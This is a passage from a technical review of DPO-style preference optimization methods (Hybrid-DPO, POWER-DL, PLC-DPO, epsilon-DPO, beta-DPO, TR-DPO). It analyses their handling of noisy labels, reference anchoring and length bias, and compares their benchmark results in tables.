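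Yuan and colleagues present Hybrid-DPO as a compromise between DPO and SimPO. In conference slides, they warn that training without a reference may over-optimize a model and make it lose "basic linguistic ability". They also describe the pairs where the reference prefers the rejected answer as the "hardest examples" and say these need the absolute margin.

They also argue that a better reference alone can't solve the problem. They computed Δref on the training pairs of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons, using three versions of Llama-3-8B as the reference: the raw model, a version fine-tuned on conversations, and that fine-tuned version after SimPO training. The stronger references favored the rejected response less often, but even the SimPO-trained one did so on about 45% of pairs. A rule that drops the reference on such pairs therefore affects a large part of the data.

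### Results

The cleanest test compares Hybrid-DPO with plain DPO, with everything else equal. Yuan and colleagues started both from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, used that model as the reference, and trained for one pass through UltraFeedback with β = 0.01 and h = 0. They then measured the agreement rate, the share of held-out pairs on which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. It was 55.9% for DPO and 60.4% for Hybrid-DPO. Hybrid-DPO's responses, judged by GPT-4, also beat DPO's 55.9% of the time (the match with DPO's agreement rate is a coincidence). The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the sampling error is a little under 2 points and the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

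The new loss trains agreement almost directly, so a higher agreement rate is weak evidence of better responses. Chen and colleagues found that agreement and win rate rise together while a model stays near its reference, but move in opposite directions once it moves too far away. In this run, both were higher under Hybrid-DPO. The model still ranked the rejected response ahead in about 40% of held-out pairs, which is consistent with the calculation that the clip is a modest change at β = 0.01. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from a setting where the clip loosens the anchor only a little.

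As a further control, Yuan and colleagues added a term to DPO that directly rewards the likelihood of the chosen response. This raised agreement only to 56.3%, so making chosen responses more likely does not by itself explain the gain.

The main results use the full recipe, with h = 10 and a SimPO-trained model as the reference. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4 on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's responses with those of a version of GPT-4 and reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for length. Arena-Hard uses 500 mostly technical prompts and does not adjust for length. "Base" models had only light fine-tuning on conversations before preference training, while "Instruct" models are the developers' own chat versions. Each cell lists the length-adjusted AlpacaEval, raw AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard win rates, in percent.

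| Model | DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 22.6 / 18.5 / 7.9 | 27.3 / 25.4 / 11.2 | 32.8 / 29.6 / 13.9 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 35.1 / 31.4 / 15.4 | 38.4 / 40.0 / 20.5 | 38.9 / 47.9 / 25.2 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 24.3 / 21.9 / 23.0 | 30.7 / 26.2 / 30.1 | 34.7 / 33.6 / 33.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.9 / 41.3 / 31.5 | 46.0 / 43.1 / 32.1 | 49.5 / 46.2 / 35.2 |

Hybrid-DPO has the highest score on every measure in every row, and it beat six other methods in the same comparison. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO and 15.1% over SimPO. In percentage points, the averages are about 8.9 and 4.2. Low starting scores, such as 7.9% for DPO on Arena-Hard, make the relative figures much larger.

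The clip accounts for only part of these gains. On the two Llama models, averaged over both AlpacaEval measures, the full recipe beats DPO by 8.9 points. Removing the added margin h lowers the average by 1.5 points, replacing the SimPO-trained reference with the ordinary one lowers it by 4.1, and doing both lowers it by 4.2. The clip alone therefore adds about 4.7 points, a little over half of the gain. Yuan and colleagues did not test DPO with the SimPO-trained reference and h but no clip, so we can't tell how much the clip adds when the reference is strong.

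The method's performance was stable for clipping thresholds around zero, and replacing the sharp maximum with a smooth curve changed AlpacaEval scores by about a point at most. The two methods took nearly the same time to train, 7.1 and 7.2 hours.

Yuan and colleagues also ran six tests of general ability. Hybrid-DPO had the highest average in three of the four settings, with large gains on a science exam and, in most settings, on a test of resistance to common misconceptions. They conclude that it maintains or improves performance on all the tasks relative to the baselines, but the math scores don't support this:

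| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Before training | DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 34.6 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 44.1 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 50.3 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 74.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 70.3 |

Hybrid-DPO scores 0.6 to 4.5 points below the starting model in all four settings, and on both Llama models it has the lowest score of the four columns. DPO also scores below the starting model in three settings. Drops like these would be expected if a looser anchor let unrelated skills drift. But preference training often lowers math scores, and Meng and colleagues' results show that the learning rate alone can cause larger drops.

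### Does the clip favor longer answers?

Yuan and colleagues sum log-probabilities over the whole response without dividing by its length. Every extra token lowers the total, so a long chosen response tends to get a low total from the reference even when its per-token average is not low. Suppose the reference's log-probability averages −0.5 per token for both responses, the chosen response has 300 tokens, and the rejected one has 250. The totals are −150 and −125, so Δref is −25 and the pair counts as disagreed purely because of length. Even if the chosen response has a slightly better average of −0.45, Δref is still −10.

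Length seems to affect these rankings in practice. Chen and colleagues note that chosen responses are usually longer, and the four preference-trained models in their comparison ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by total log-probability, but 53% to 54% after dividing by length. Length probably also explains some of the 45% disagreement that Yuan and colleagues found, though they did not compute a length-adjusted figure. Very large disagreements, which produce premature satisfaction at β = 0.01, are especially likely to reflect a difference in length.

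In DPO, subtracting Δref offsets much of this effect, because the reference's total log-probability also falls with length. The clip removes that offset for pairs where the reference prefers the rejected answer. If the chosen answer is longer, the policy must then make it more probable in total than the shorter one, which it can do by making long text more likely in general. Meng and colleagues tested a similar loss when they removed length normalization from SimPO. The length-adjusted win rate of Mistral-7B Base fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below the 15.1% for DPO in the same experiments, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. The correlation between response length and average log-probability was 0.82 under that loss, 0.59 under DPO and 0.34 under ordinary SimPO.

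Hybrid-DPO shows nothing as bad as this, perhaps because it keeps DPO's loss on pairs where the reference prefers the chosen answer. If longer answers explained its lead over SimPO, that lead should be larger in raw win rate than in length-adjusted win rate. The table also includes three comparisons that Yuan and colleagues ran on another dataset and other models.

| Setting | Length-adjusted gain over SimPO (points) | Raw gain over SimPO (points) |
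|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| HelpSteer2 dataset | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.3 | 8.5 |

On Mistral-7B Instruct, almost all of the advantage disappears after adjusting for length, and the remaining half point is well within sampling error. Of the other three main settings, only Llama-3-8B Base shows a similar but smaller drop. Two of the three further comparisons also show a drop. But at least 3.5 points remain after the adjustment in every setting except Mistral-7B Instruct, so length does not explain the result as a whole.

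It may explain more of what the clip does by itself. In the controlled run on Llama-3-8B Base, the clip alone scored 28.8% with the length adjustment and 28.5% without it. SimPO scored 30.7% and 26.2% on the same model, so the clip alone was ahead only without the adjustment.

However, a simple explanation based on long chosen responses doesn't fit the pattern across models. Meng and colleagues report that the preference data for Mistral-7B Base has a strong length bias, while the two responses in the Instruct data have similar lengths. The clip should therefore encourage long answers more in the Base setting, but the large gap appears in the Instruct setting. The most direct evidence would be the length of the models' responses, which Yuan and colleagues do not report.

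### Safeguards and wrong labels

Yuan and colleagues tracked one quantity separately for the pairs where the reference prefers the rejected answer, the average policy margin on held-out examples. It rose faster and higher under Hybrid-DPO than under DPO. This confirms that the clip moves the policy toward the labels on those pairs. It can't show whether the chosen responses were better, because the labels define the margin.

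The Hybrid-DPO experiments leave out three measurements that would show a loss of safeguards: KL for disagreed and agreed pairs separately, the true reward of new responses to the prompts behind disagreed pairs, and whether the models still refuse harmful requests. If the reference favors a refusal and a careless label favors compliance, the pair counts as disagreed and Hybrid-DPO removes its anchor. UltraFeedback would reveal little about such cases because, as Meng and colleagues note, it mainly concerns helpfulness.

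Hybrid-DPO assumes that labels are generally reliable. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that under severe label noise, when the reference is right to disagree with the label, their method may amplify the noise compared with DPO.

Hybrid-DPO can move the policy toward the wrong answer even when most labels are right. For example, suppose the reference correctly favors response B over response A by 50 nats on a group of similar pairs, but 40% of the labels wrongly choose A. Under DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the policy moves toward B. Under Hybrid-DPO, pairs with correct labels still start at 0.5, but pairs with wrong labels, which disagree with the reference, start at 0.99 when β = 0.1. The total push toward A is then 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.40, against 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 toward B, so the policy starts moving toward A.

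For large disagreements at β = 0.1, this reversal happens when more than about a third of the labels in such a group are wrong. At β = 0.01, with the same 50 nats, the threshold is about 45%. Below these thresholds the policy still moves in the right direction at first, but the wrong labels have more influence than they would under DPO.

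## When the reference disagrees because the label is wrong

When the reference and the label disagree on a pair, Hybrid-DPO always overrules the reference, regardless of which one is wrong. We can use simple probability to calculate how often to expect each to be wrong.

### What a disagreement is evidence of

Suppose one response in each pair is better, the label picks it 80% of the time and the reference 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The label is right and the reference wrong on 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of pairs. The reverse happens on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. So they disagree on 44% of pairs, and the label is wrong on 27% of those. Where they agree, the label is wrong on 14% of pairs.

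If the reference also ranks 80% of pairs correctly, only 32% of pairs are disagreed, but half of their labels are wrong. In general, if the label is right with probability a and the reference with probability b, the odds that the label on a disagreed pair is wrong are

(1 − a)/a · b/(1 − b).

A better reference therefore disagrees with the labels less often but is riskier to overrule. The risk is greatest on the kinds of pairs where the reference is most reliable. Suppose the reference is right on 95% of pairs that call for a refusal, and the labels are right on 90%. The two disagree on only 14% of those pairs, but the label is wrong in 68% of the disagreements. Overruling the reference every time they disagree would mostly teach the model errors on these pairs, even if it worked well on the rest of the data.

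Good estimates of a and b are scarce, because both require knowing which response is really better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as the range that covers most annotation noise, which is a rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues found that reference models rarely rank pairs accurately, and that fine-tuning them on the chosen responses barely helps, but they measured accuracy against the labels themselves. The same is true of the finding by Yuan and colleagues that even a SimPO-trained reference disagrees with about 45% of UltraFeedback's labels. If errors are independent, that 45% implies a reference accuracy for each possible label accuracy:

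| Assumed label accuracy | Implied reference accuracy | Wrong labels on disagreed pairs | Wrong labels on agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55.6% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 56.3% | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| 80% | 58.3% | 25.9% | 15.2% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 41.7% | 20.5% |

In every row, most labels on disagreed pairs are right, so following the label on those pairs is better on average. But wrong labels are 1.5 to 2 times as common there as on agreed pairs.

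It is a strong assumption that the labels and the reference make errors independently. In the earlier example, the labels are right 80% of the time and the reference is right 60% of the time. If both are wrong on 15% of pairs instead of 8%, only 17% of the labels the reference disagrees with are wrong, compared with 21% of those it agrees with. Shared errors make it safer to follow a label when the reference disagrees, but they also leave more wrong labels undetected among pairs where the two agree. A reference that has already trained on the same labels, like the SimPO-trained one, probably shares some of their errors. Whatever the correlation, most of the labels the reference disagrees with are wrong only if the reference is more accurate than the labels.

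Length may bias the reference and the raters in opposite directions. The reference's total log-probability favors short responses, while raters sometimes choose a response just because it is long. When they do, the reference will tend to prefer the shorter, better response, so these label errors occur mainly in pairs where the reference disagrees with the label.

In some pairs, neither response is better. Chen and colleagues observed that the pairs that are hardest for DPO to correct, those where the reference strongly favors the rejected response, are much longer than the easy ones. They also observed that the easy pairs generally have less ambiguous labels. On an ambiguous pair, neither the label nor the reference is a good reason to move the policy far.

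### Two kinds of damage from a chance label

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies labels that are wrong by chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, raters still choose the worse response 27% of the time. These errors average out over many comparisons, but if a response appears only once in the data, its only label may be wrong. This problem is common when developers use a dataset of other models' responses, because the responses their own model favors may be rare in that dataset.

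Rashidinejad and Tian call the resulting failures reward hacking, though no one has designed a flawed reward here and the only fault is too little data. They distinguish two types:

- Type I: a poor response that the data rarely cover wins a comparison by chance, and training makes it more likely.
- Type II: a good response that the data rarely cover loses a comparison by chance, and training makes a good starting model worse.

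They prove that both can happen using a three-armed bandit, a problem with three possible actions and no prompt. The policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^θ, where each θ is between 0 and 1. Of N comparisons, nearly all are between actions 1 and 2, and on average one is between actions 1 and 3. Action 3 appears in exactly one comparison with probability at least 1/e, and the worse action wins that comparison with probability 1/(1 + e). The chance that both occur is therefore at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%.

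When this happens, only one label gives information about action 3. With the other two parameters held at their best values, the DPO loss keeps falling as θ for action 3 moves in the direction of that label, until θ reaches the limit of its range. The anchor strength β changes how steep the loss is but not where it is lowest. The table works through one case of each type. In both cases, the starting policy is the best available.

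| | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards of actions 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Probability of action 3 before training | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Probability of action 3 after DPO | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean true reward before training | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Mean true reward after DPO | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| KL from the starting policy (nats) | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The true reward drops substantially in both cases, although the policy moves only about a tenth of a nat. Rashidinejad and Tian show more generally that, with at least the same 10% probability, DPO, IPO and SimPO can fall short of the best policy by more than 0.15 in Type I and more than 0.1 in Type II. This holds for DPO at every β and, over a range of settings, for χPO, a DPO variant that penalizes divergence more heavily.

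The proof constructs these worst cases and assumes that training minimizes the loss completely. Real training usually stops earlier, and a stronger anchor makes the gradient fade sooner. So the propositions show that a small KL doesn't rule out damage, but they don't show how often damage occurs in ordinary runs.

In both cases in the table, the harmful comparison is a disagreed pair with a wrong label. Hybrid-DPO would end with the same policy as DPO, but would reach it faster because it initially gives that pair more weight.

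### POWER and dynamic labels

Rashidinejad and Tian propose a separate remedy for each type. The first, POWER, looks for the policy that does best under the most pessimistic reward function that still fits the labels. After some algebra, and with L standing for a response's average log-probability per token under the policy, the loss on one pair becomes

−log σ( β[ L(chosen) − L(rejected) + 1/|chosen| − 1/|rejected| ] ) − ηβ · L(chosen).

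The first term resembles SimPO's loss, with a margin that depends on the two lengths. The second makes chosen responses more likely, by an amount that η controls. In the Type I bandit, actions 1 and 2 win almost all the comparisons, so the second term raises their probability at the expense of action 3. This effect outweighs the one wrong label once η exceeds about 4.7/(N − 4.7). More generally, POWER's shortfall relative to any policy that the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. POWER doesn't help with Type II, where the good action rarely appears in the data. The policy still loses more than 0.2 of true reward in that case.

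The second remedy, dynamic labels, lets a label fade if the data behind it are thin. Take two responses, and let d be the log-odds with which the policy prefers the first. Let n be the share of all comparisons that are between these two, p the share of those that the first one won, and α the learning rate. In a simplified setting, each training step changes d by

α · n · [ (2p − 1)·l + (1 − p) − σ(d) ],

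where l is the label. With l fixed at 1, the bracket equals p − σ(d), so training stops when the policy's preference matches the data. With dynamic labels, l starts at 1 and moves a fraction γ of the way, at each step, toward the value that would make the bracket zero. The policy moves toward the label at a speed proportional to α·n, while the label moves toward the policy at a speed set by γ. If the comparison is rare, the label gives way first.

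Rashidinejad and Tian prove that d can move by at most α·n·p/γ in total when coverage is low, and that the policy approaches the data's preference exponentially fast when coverage is high. For a policy that starts out indifferent and a comparison that the first response always wins, solving their equations gives a final preference for that response of 51% when α·n/γ is 0.1, 60% at 1, 84% at 10 and 97% at 100. With fixed labels, the preference would approach 100% in all four cases.

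The combined method, POWER-DL, has no reference model in its loss. It stays near the starting model only where gradients vanish, so data coverage determines where the model is anchored. This fits the earlier theoretical result by Aouad and colleagues that the best KL budget grows with the number of relevant comparisons. It also means the starting model's mistakes remain wherever there is too little data to correct them.

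Coverage is hard to define for text, though. In a bandit the same comparison recurs, but in a preference dataset almost every response appears once. For their language models, Rashidinejad and Tian used each pair's own label as the empirical preference instead of estimating coverage. With p = 1 in the equations, the label drifts toward the current policy's preference for the pair. The policy can still learn a preference that many similar pairs support, because those pairs move it before the labels have faded. But labels also fade on pairs that the policy learns slowly for some other reason. The effect may be mild in practice. One of their runs used γ = 0.1 and two passes through the data, so if a label changes only when its pair comes up in training, it is still at least 0.9 on the second pass.

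*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) presents a theory in which the damage from label noise depends on the sample size, how tightly the data cluster and how well the clusters are separated. It recommends checking these properties before training, since ordinary methods may work despite noise in well-structured data but be very sensitive to it otherwise.

### Results against DPO

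Rashidinejad and Tian trained Llama-3-8B on two datasets, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) and UltraFeedback. The Base models learned from existing responses. For the Instruct models, they sampled new responses from the model itself and used a reward model to choose the best and worst. Each cell gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate and the Arena-Hard win rate, in percent.

| Setting | DPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
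|---|---|---|---|
| Base, HelpSteer2 | 18.5 / 10.0 | 29.6 / 19.0 | 31.5 / 21.5 |
| Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 40.9 / 29.6 | 43.5 / 31.5 | 47.2 / 34.8 |
| Base, UltraFeedback | 22.5 / 13.3 | 23.7 / 16.0 | 27.0 / 17.3 |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 44.2 / 38.4 | 46.9 / 38.0 | 49.0 / 41.5 |

On AlpacaEval, POWER-DL beats DPO by 7.1 points on average, and dynamic labels account for 2.7 points of that gain. The largest gain, 13 points, comes from the small dataset of other models' responses, as the theory of thin coverage would predict. Dynamic labels are meant to protect a good starting model, so they should help the Instruct models most, but the results don't clearly fit that prediction. They added 3.6 and 2.0 points for the Instruct models and 2.0 and 3.3 points for the Base models.

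The authors also tested whether the models kept their mathematical skills:

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Before training | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, HelpSteer2 | 37.1 | 32.5 | 23.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| Base, UltraFeedback | 47.3 | 52.8 | 42.8 | 46.3 | 54.4 |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 75.3 | 75.7 | 72.4 | 75.7 | 76.2 |

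POWER-DL never falls more than 0.6 points below the starting model, but two of the UltraFeedback figures are doubtful. POWER-DL's results for the Base model are identical to those of another method, ROPO, on all eight tasks in the published table, and DPO's results for the Instruct model are identical to those of a different method on HelpSteer2. Both look like copying errors. The HelpSteer2 rows don't have this problem, and they show POWER-DL avoiding most of DPO's 4.6-point loss on the Base model. However, DPO with an added term for the likelihood of chosen responses reached 42.1% in the same setting, so a model can keep its math skills without dynamic labels.

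### How opposite rules can both raise scores

Yuan and colleagues' Hybrid-DPO strengthens the training signal on pairs where the reference disagrees with the label, while Rashidinejad and Tian's dynamic labels weaken it on pairs with little supporting data. The methods conflict only when the reference disagrees with a label that has little support. If thousands of similar pairs contradict the reference, both methods follow the labels. If the reference agrees with a poorly supported label, Hybrid-DPO behaves like DPO, while dynamic labels still limit how much the policy changes.

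Both recipes can improve the average score, even where they conflict. If 73% of the labels that the reference disagrees with are right, pushing harder on all of them helps more often than it hurts. Holding back on poorly covered pairs gives up some correct lessons but preserves good behavior that a label set by chance would have spoiled. Both recipes also change other things, and the clip and the dynamic labels each explain only part of their recipe's lead over DPO. A language model judges these benchmarks, so learning an error that it shares with the labels counts as an improvement.

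When Chen and colleagues multiplied Δref by factors from 0 to 2 on every pair, win rates again fell once the model had moved too far from the reference. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that training on the most difficult UltraFeedback pairs, those with high validation loss, lowered win rates by 9.4% across four models. This counts against the view that the hardest examples need the strongest push. But the reference doesn't necessarily disagree with the label on difficult pairs, and those pairs aren't necessarily mislabeled. Some may just be too hard for a model of that size to learn.

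### Reversing suspicious labels

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further than fading a label and sometimes trains against it. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, the method computes β(Δθ − Δref), which measures how far training has moved the policy toward the label, then subtracts a running average over recent pairs and divides by their spread. A very low score means that the policy, having learned from all the other pairs, has moved against the label or lagged behind. The method uses this score to mix three losses: the usual DPO loss, the same loss with the label reversed, and a loss that discourages any strong preference. The score differs from the sign of Δref, which has no effect on it until training has moved the policy.

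To test it, Cho and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives win rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model against DPO trained on the original labels, as judged by a reward model on 80 prompts.

| Share of labels swapped | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
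| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

Dr.DPO and ROPO are earlier methods for noisy labels. With 80 prompts, the sampling error is more than five points, which probably explains why two of the methods seem to do best with a fifth of the labels wrong. Still, PLC-DPO leads in every column, and it beat DPO even with 30% of its labels swapped.

In an ablation without added noise, removing the reversed loss cut the average win rate over DPO from 59.0% to 51.6%. A version that only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs scored 53.4%, so training against suspicious labels did better than just giving them less weight. However, Cho and colleagues ran the ablation on the four benchmarks with the clearest trend, which leaves out two where the full method lost to plain DPO.

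The method is far from reliable at detecting bad labels. With 20% of labels swapped, a swapped pair scored as more suspicious than an unswapped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves with equal spread, only about 42% of the most suspicious fifth of pairs would have swapped labels. Reversing all of those outright would therefore create more wrong labels than it fixed, which is a good reason to mix the losses gradually. The average weight on reversal was already 27% when only 5% of labels were swapped, partly because the method compares each pair with the average, and many pairs score below average even in clean data.

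Cho and colleagues did not include Hybrid-DPO in their comparison, so its behavior under added noise can only be calculated. Random swaps are the easy case for any method that relies on the model's own preferences. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) adds noise in the same way, by swapping each pair with a fixed probability, so the errors are independent of the reference. Real raters make systematic mistakes, such as favoring long or confident answers, and a model can learn the same habits. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their signal may be unreliable when the policy and the reference share systematic errors.

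## Setting the anchor by the model's own confidence

PLC-DPO uses the model's own margins to decide which labels to trust, while other methods use them to set the anchor strength β. Two of these, β-DPO and ε-DPO, tend to adjust β in opposite directions on the same pairs. Both base the adjustment on how far the policy has moved during training, not on which response the reference favored at the start.

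### How ε-DPO chooses β for each pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate whether a slightly looser anchor would separate a pair's chosen and rejected responses more clearly. Testing this directly would mean training a new model for every β, so they use the two models that DPO already runs.

The estimate follows from the tilted-reference formula. Replacing β with β/λ turns the optimal policy π into one proportional to π^λ · πref^(1−λ). Lee and colleagues apply this token by token, to the logits, which are the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. Writing fθ for the policy's logits and fref for the reference's, each training step goes as follows:

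1. Take two nearby anchor strengths, β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01 these are about 1% below and 1% above the current β.
2. Estimate the looser policy with the logits (1 + ε)·fθ − ε·fref, and the tighter one with (1 − ε)·fθ + ε·fref.
3. Compute the pair's margin, log π(chosen) − log π(rejected), under the looser, current and tighter policies.
4. If the margin falls steadily from looser to tighter, train on this pair with the lower β. If it rises steadily, use the higher β. Otherwise leave β alone.
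5. After the update, make the average of the batch's β values the baseline for the next step.

The second step assumes the current policy is optimal for the current β, an assumption that is least accurate early in training. Models with a larger ε tended to score worse at first, and Lee and colleagues suspect this is why.

Expanding the formulas for small ε shows what the test measures. If the mixing applied to whole responses, the looser policy's margin would be Δθ + ε(Δθ − Δref), so β would fall whenever the policy had moved toward the label. Token-by-token mixing adds a correction, because the probabilities must sum to one at every token. The condition for lowering β becomes

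Δθ − Δref > Kc − Kr,

where Kc is the sum, over the tokens of the chosen response, of the KL between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions, and Kr is the same sum for the rejected response. Suppose Δref is −10 and Δθ is 5, so the policy has moved 15 nats toward the label. If Kc is 20 and Kr is 12, the difference is only 8 and β goes down.

Lee and colleagues observed the same tendency in models trained with DPO on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human comparisons between chatbot responses. On average, pairs that qualified for a lower β had larger implicit margins, β(Δθ − Δref), than pairs that qualified for a higher one. The correction also favors lowering β when the rejected response is longer, since a longer response accumulates more KL. The four examples in their appendix fit this pattern, but they are extreme cases.

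ε-DPO therefore tightens the anchor on confusing pairs and loosens it where the policy has already moved furthest toward the label. Hybrid-DPO, by contrast, loosens it where the reference favored the rejected response. The worry with ε-DPO is that movement leads to a looser anchor, which allows more movement.

This loop has little effect on any single pair. With ε = 0.01, two pairs in the same batch can differ in β by at most 2%, and each pair appears once in a single pass through the data. Lowering β also slightly weakens the gradient until β(Δθ − Δref) reaches about 1.28, a movement of 128 nats at β = 0.01. Lee and colleagues accordingly describe a higher β as a stronger training signal for confusing pairs. Any substantial loosening of the anchor has to come from the shared baseline.

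### The opposite rule in β-DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, raise β when the implicit margin is large. Their per-pair formula is

βi = β0 · [1 + k(Mi − M0)],

where Mi is the pair's implicit margin at the benchmark strength β0, M0 is a running average, and k, between 0 and 1, sets the sensitivity.

Their reasoning comes from an experiment with two versions of Anthropic-HH. One kept the original pairs, whose responses are often close in quality. The other replaced the rejected responses with a small fine-tuned model's output, which made the two responses in each pair easier to tell apart. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from about 42% to 33%. On the easy pairs, a higher β helped. Wu and colleagues conclude that close pairs are informative and should produce large updates, while easy pairs make overfitting more likely.

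The per-pair version failed, so β-DPO uses the batch's average margin to set one β for the whole batch. The table gives win rates against the dataset's chosen responses for different mixtures of the two versions.

| Share of easy pairs | DPO | β set per pair | β set per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 34.9% |

Wu and colleagues found that per-pair control widened the spread of implicit margins, which they attribute to extreme values of β. With k = 0.5, for example, the formula triples the usual β for a pair whose margin is 4 above average and sets it to zero for a pair whose margin is 2 below. Lee and colleagues suspect that the rule gives too little weight to confusing pairs. The results can't show which explanation is right, because ε-DPO differs from per-pair β-DPO in both the size and direction of its adjustments.

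A large implicit margin is also poor evidence that a label is right. Lee and colleagues give an example that they consider close to a reversed label. A user asks about the singer Bessie Smith's background, and the chosen response offers only links, while the rejected one attempts a biography. The trained policy's implicit margin on this pair was still 88. β-DPO's rule would raise β here and ε-DPO's would lower it, but the policy has already learned the doubtful label by this point, so the gradient is close to zero and neither change would matter much.

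Wu and colleagues try to limit such damage by dropping a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs whose margins are far from average in either direction. Of the other filters they tested, the best dropped the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, which they think are especially likely to have reversed labels. In DPO, the gradient weight is largest where the policy has moved against the label, so this filter discards the pairs that a method for correcting persistent wrong rankings would push hardest.

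*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) weights each pair using a separate reward model, so the policy's own movement doesn't feed back into the weight.

### How a moving baseline compounds

In ε-DPO, let p₋ be the share of a batch that gets a lower β and p₊ the share that gets a higher one. Each step then multiplies the baseline by

1 − p₋ · ε/(1 + ε) + p₊ · ε/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.01, p₋ = 40% and p₊ = 10%, the factor is 0.997. After 400 steps, β is at 31% of its starting value. One pass through UltraFeedback takes about 480 steps at Lee and colleagues' batch size of 128, so 400 steps is a realistic length. The table shows β after 400 steps, relative to its starting value, for the three values of ε they tried.

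| Lowered / raised | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 10% | 55% | 31% | 10% |
| 25% / 25% | 101% | 102% | 108% |
| 10% / 40% | 183% | 338% | 1,186% |

These shares are illustrative, and real ones change during training. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so β stays the same on every pair. Lee and colleagues' training curves show both shares growing with ε, while KL and win rate rise faster. This is consistent with a falling baseline but doesn't prove it, since a higher β can also strengthen updates.

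Nothing in the rule pulls β back to its starting value, because β doesn't appear in the test. The baseline also applies to every pair. In the 40/10 example, a confusing pair at step 400 gets about 31% of the original β, even after its own 1% increase, because confident pairs have lowered the baseline. The effect is limited because the learning rate has fallen to about 8% of its peak by then.

### Moving the reference instead

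*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) keeps β fixed and updates the reference model during training. Its method, TR-DPO, either copies the policy into the reference every τ steps (a hard update) or blends a fraction α of the policy's weights into the reference at each step (a soft update). After a hard update, Δref equals Δθ on every pair, so the gradient weight returns to one half and the policy can move another z/β before the loss flattens.

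They argue that this reduces overoptimization. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and once the loss has flattened, training can't easily reverse the drop. Resetting the reference restores the loss's curvature. Rafailov and colleagues saw DPO shift probability onto sequences outside the preference data in an artificial task. On the same task, TR-DPO shifted probability away from those sequences.

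How often to reset matters a great deal. The table compares TR-DPO with DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using GPT-4's verdicts on 500 prompts per dataset. The remaining verdicts were ties.

| Steps between resets | Anthropic-HH, win / loss | Reddit summaries, win / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.6% / 51.0% | 30.4% / 59.6% |
| 128 | 39.8% / 40.0% | 36.8% / 49.8% |
| 256 | 41.0% / 35.0% | 42.4% / 44.8% |
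| 512 | 41.8% / 34.2% | 47.4% / 42.0% |

With a reset every 512 steps, the dataset sizes imply only two resets on Anthropic-HH and one on the summaries, near the end of training. On Llama-3-8B Base, the best interval was 32 steps, or about 14 resets, which raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 18.2% to 27.7%. The results of soft updates varied just as much. With α = 0.8, the Llama model reached 27.3%, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the same setting lost to DPO on 75.4% of the summaries.

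### Benchmarks and the KL frontier

The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B Instruct. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers and tuned the learning rate and ε for their own method.

| Method | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | not reported |
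| TR-DPO, hard | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
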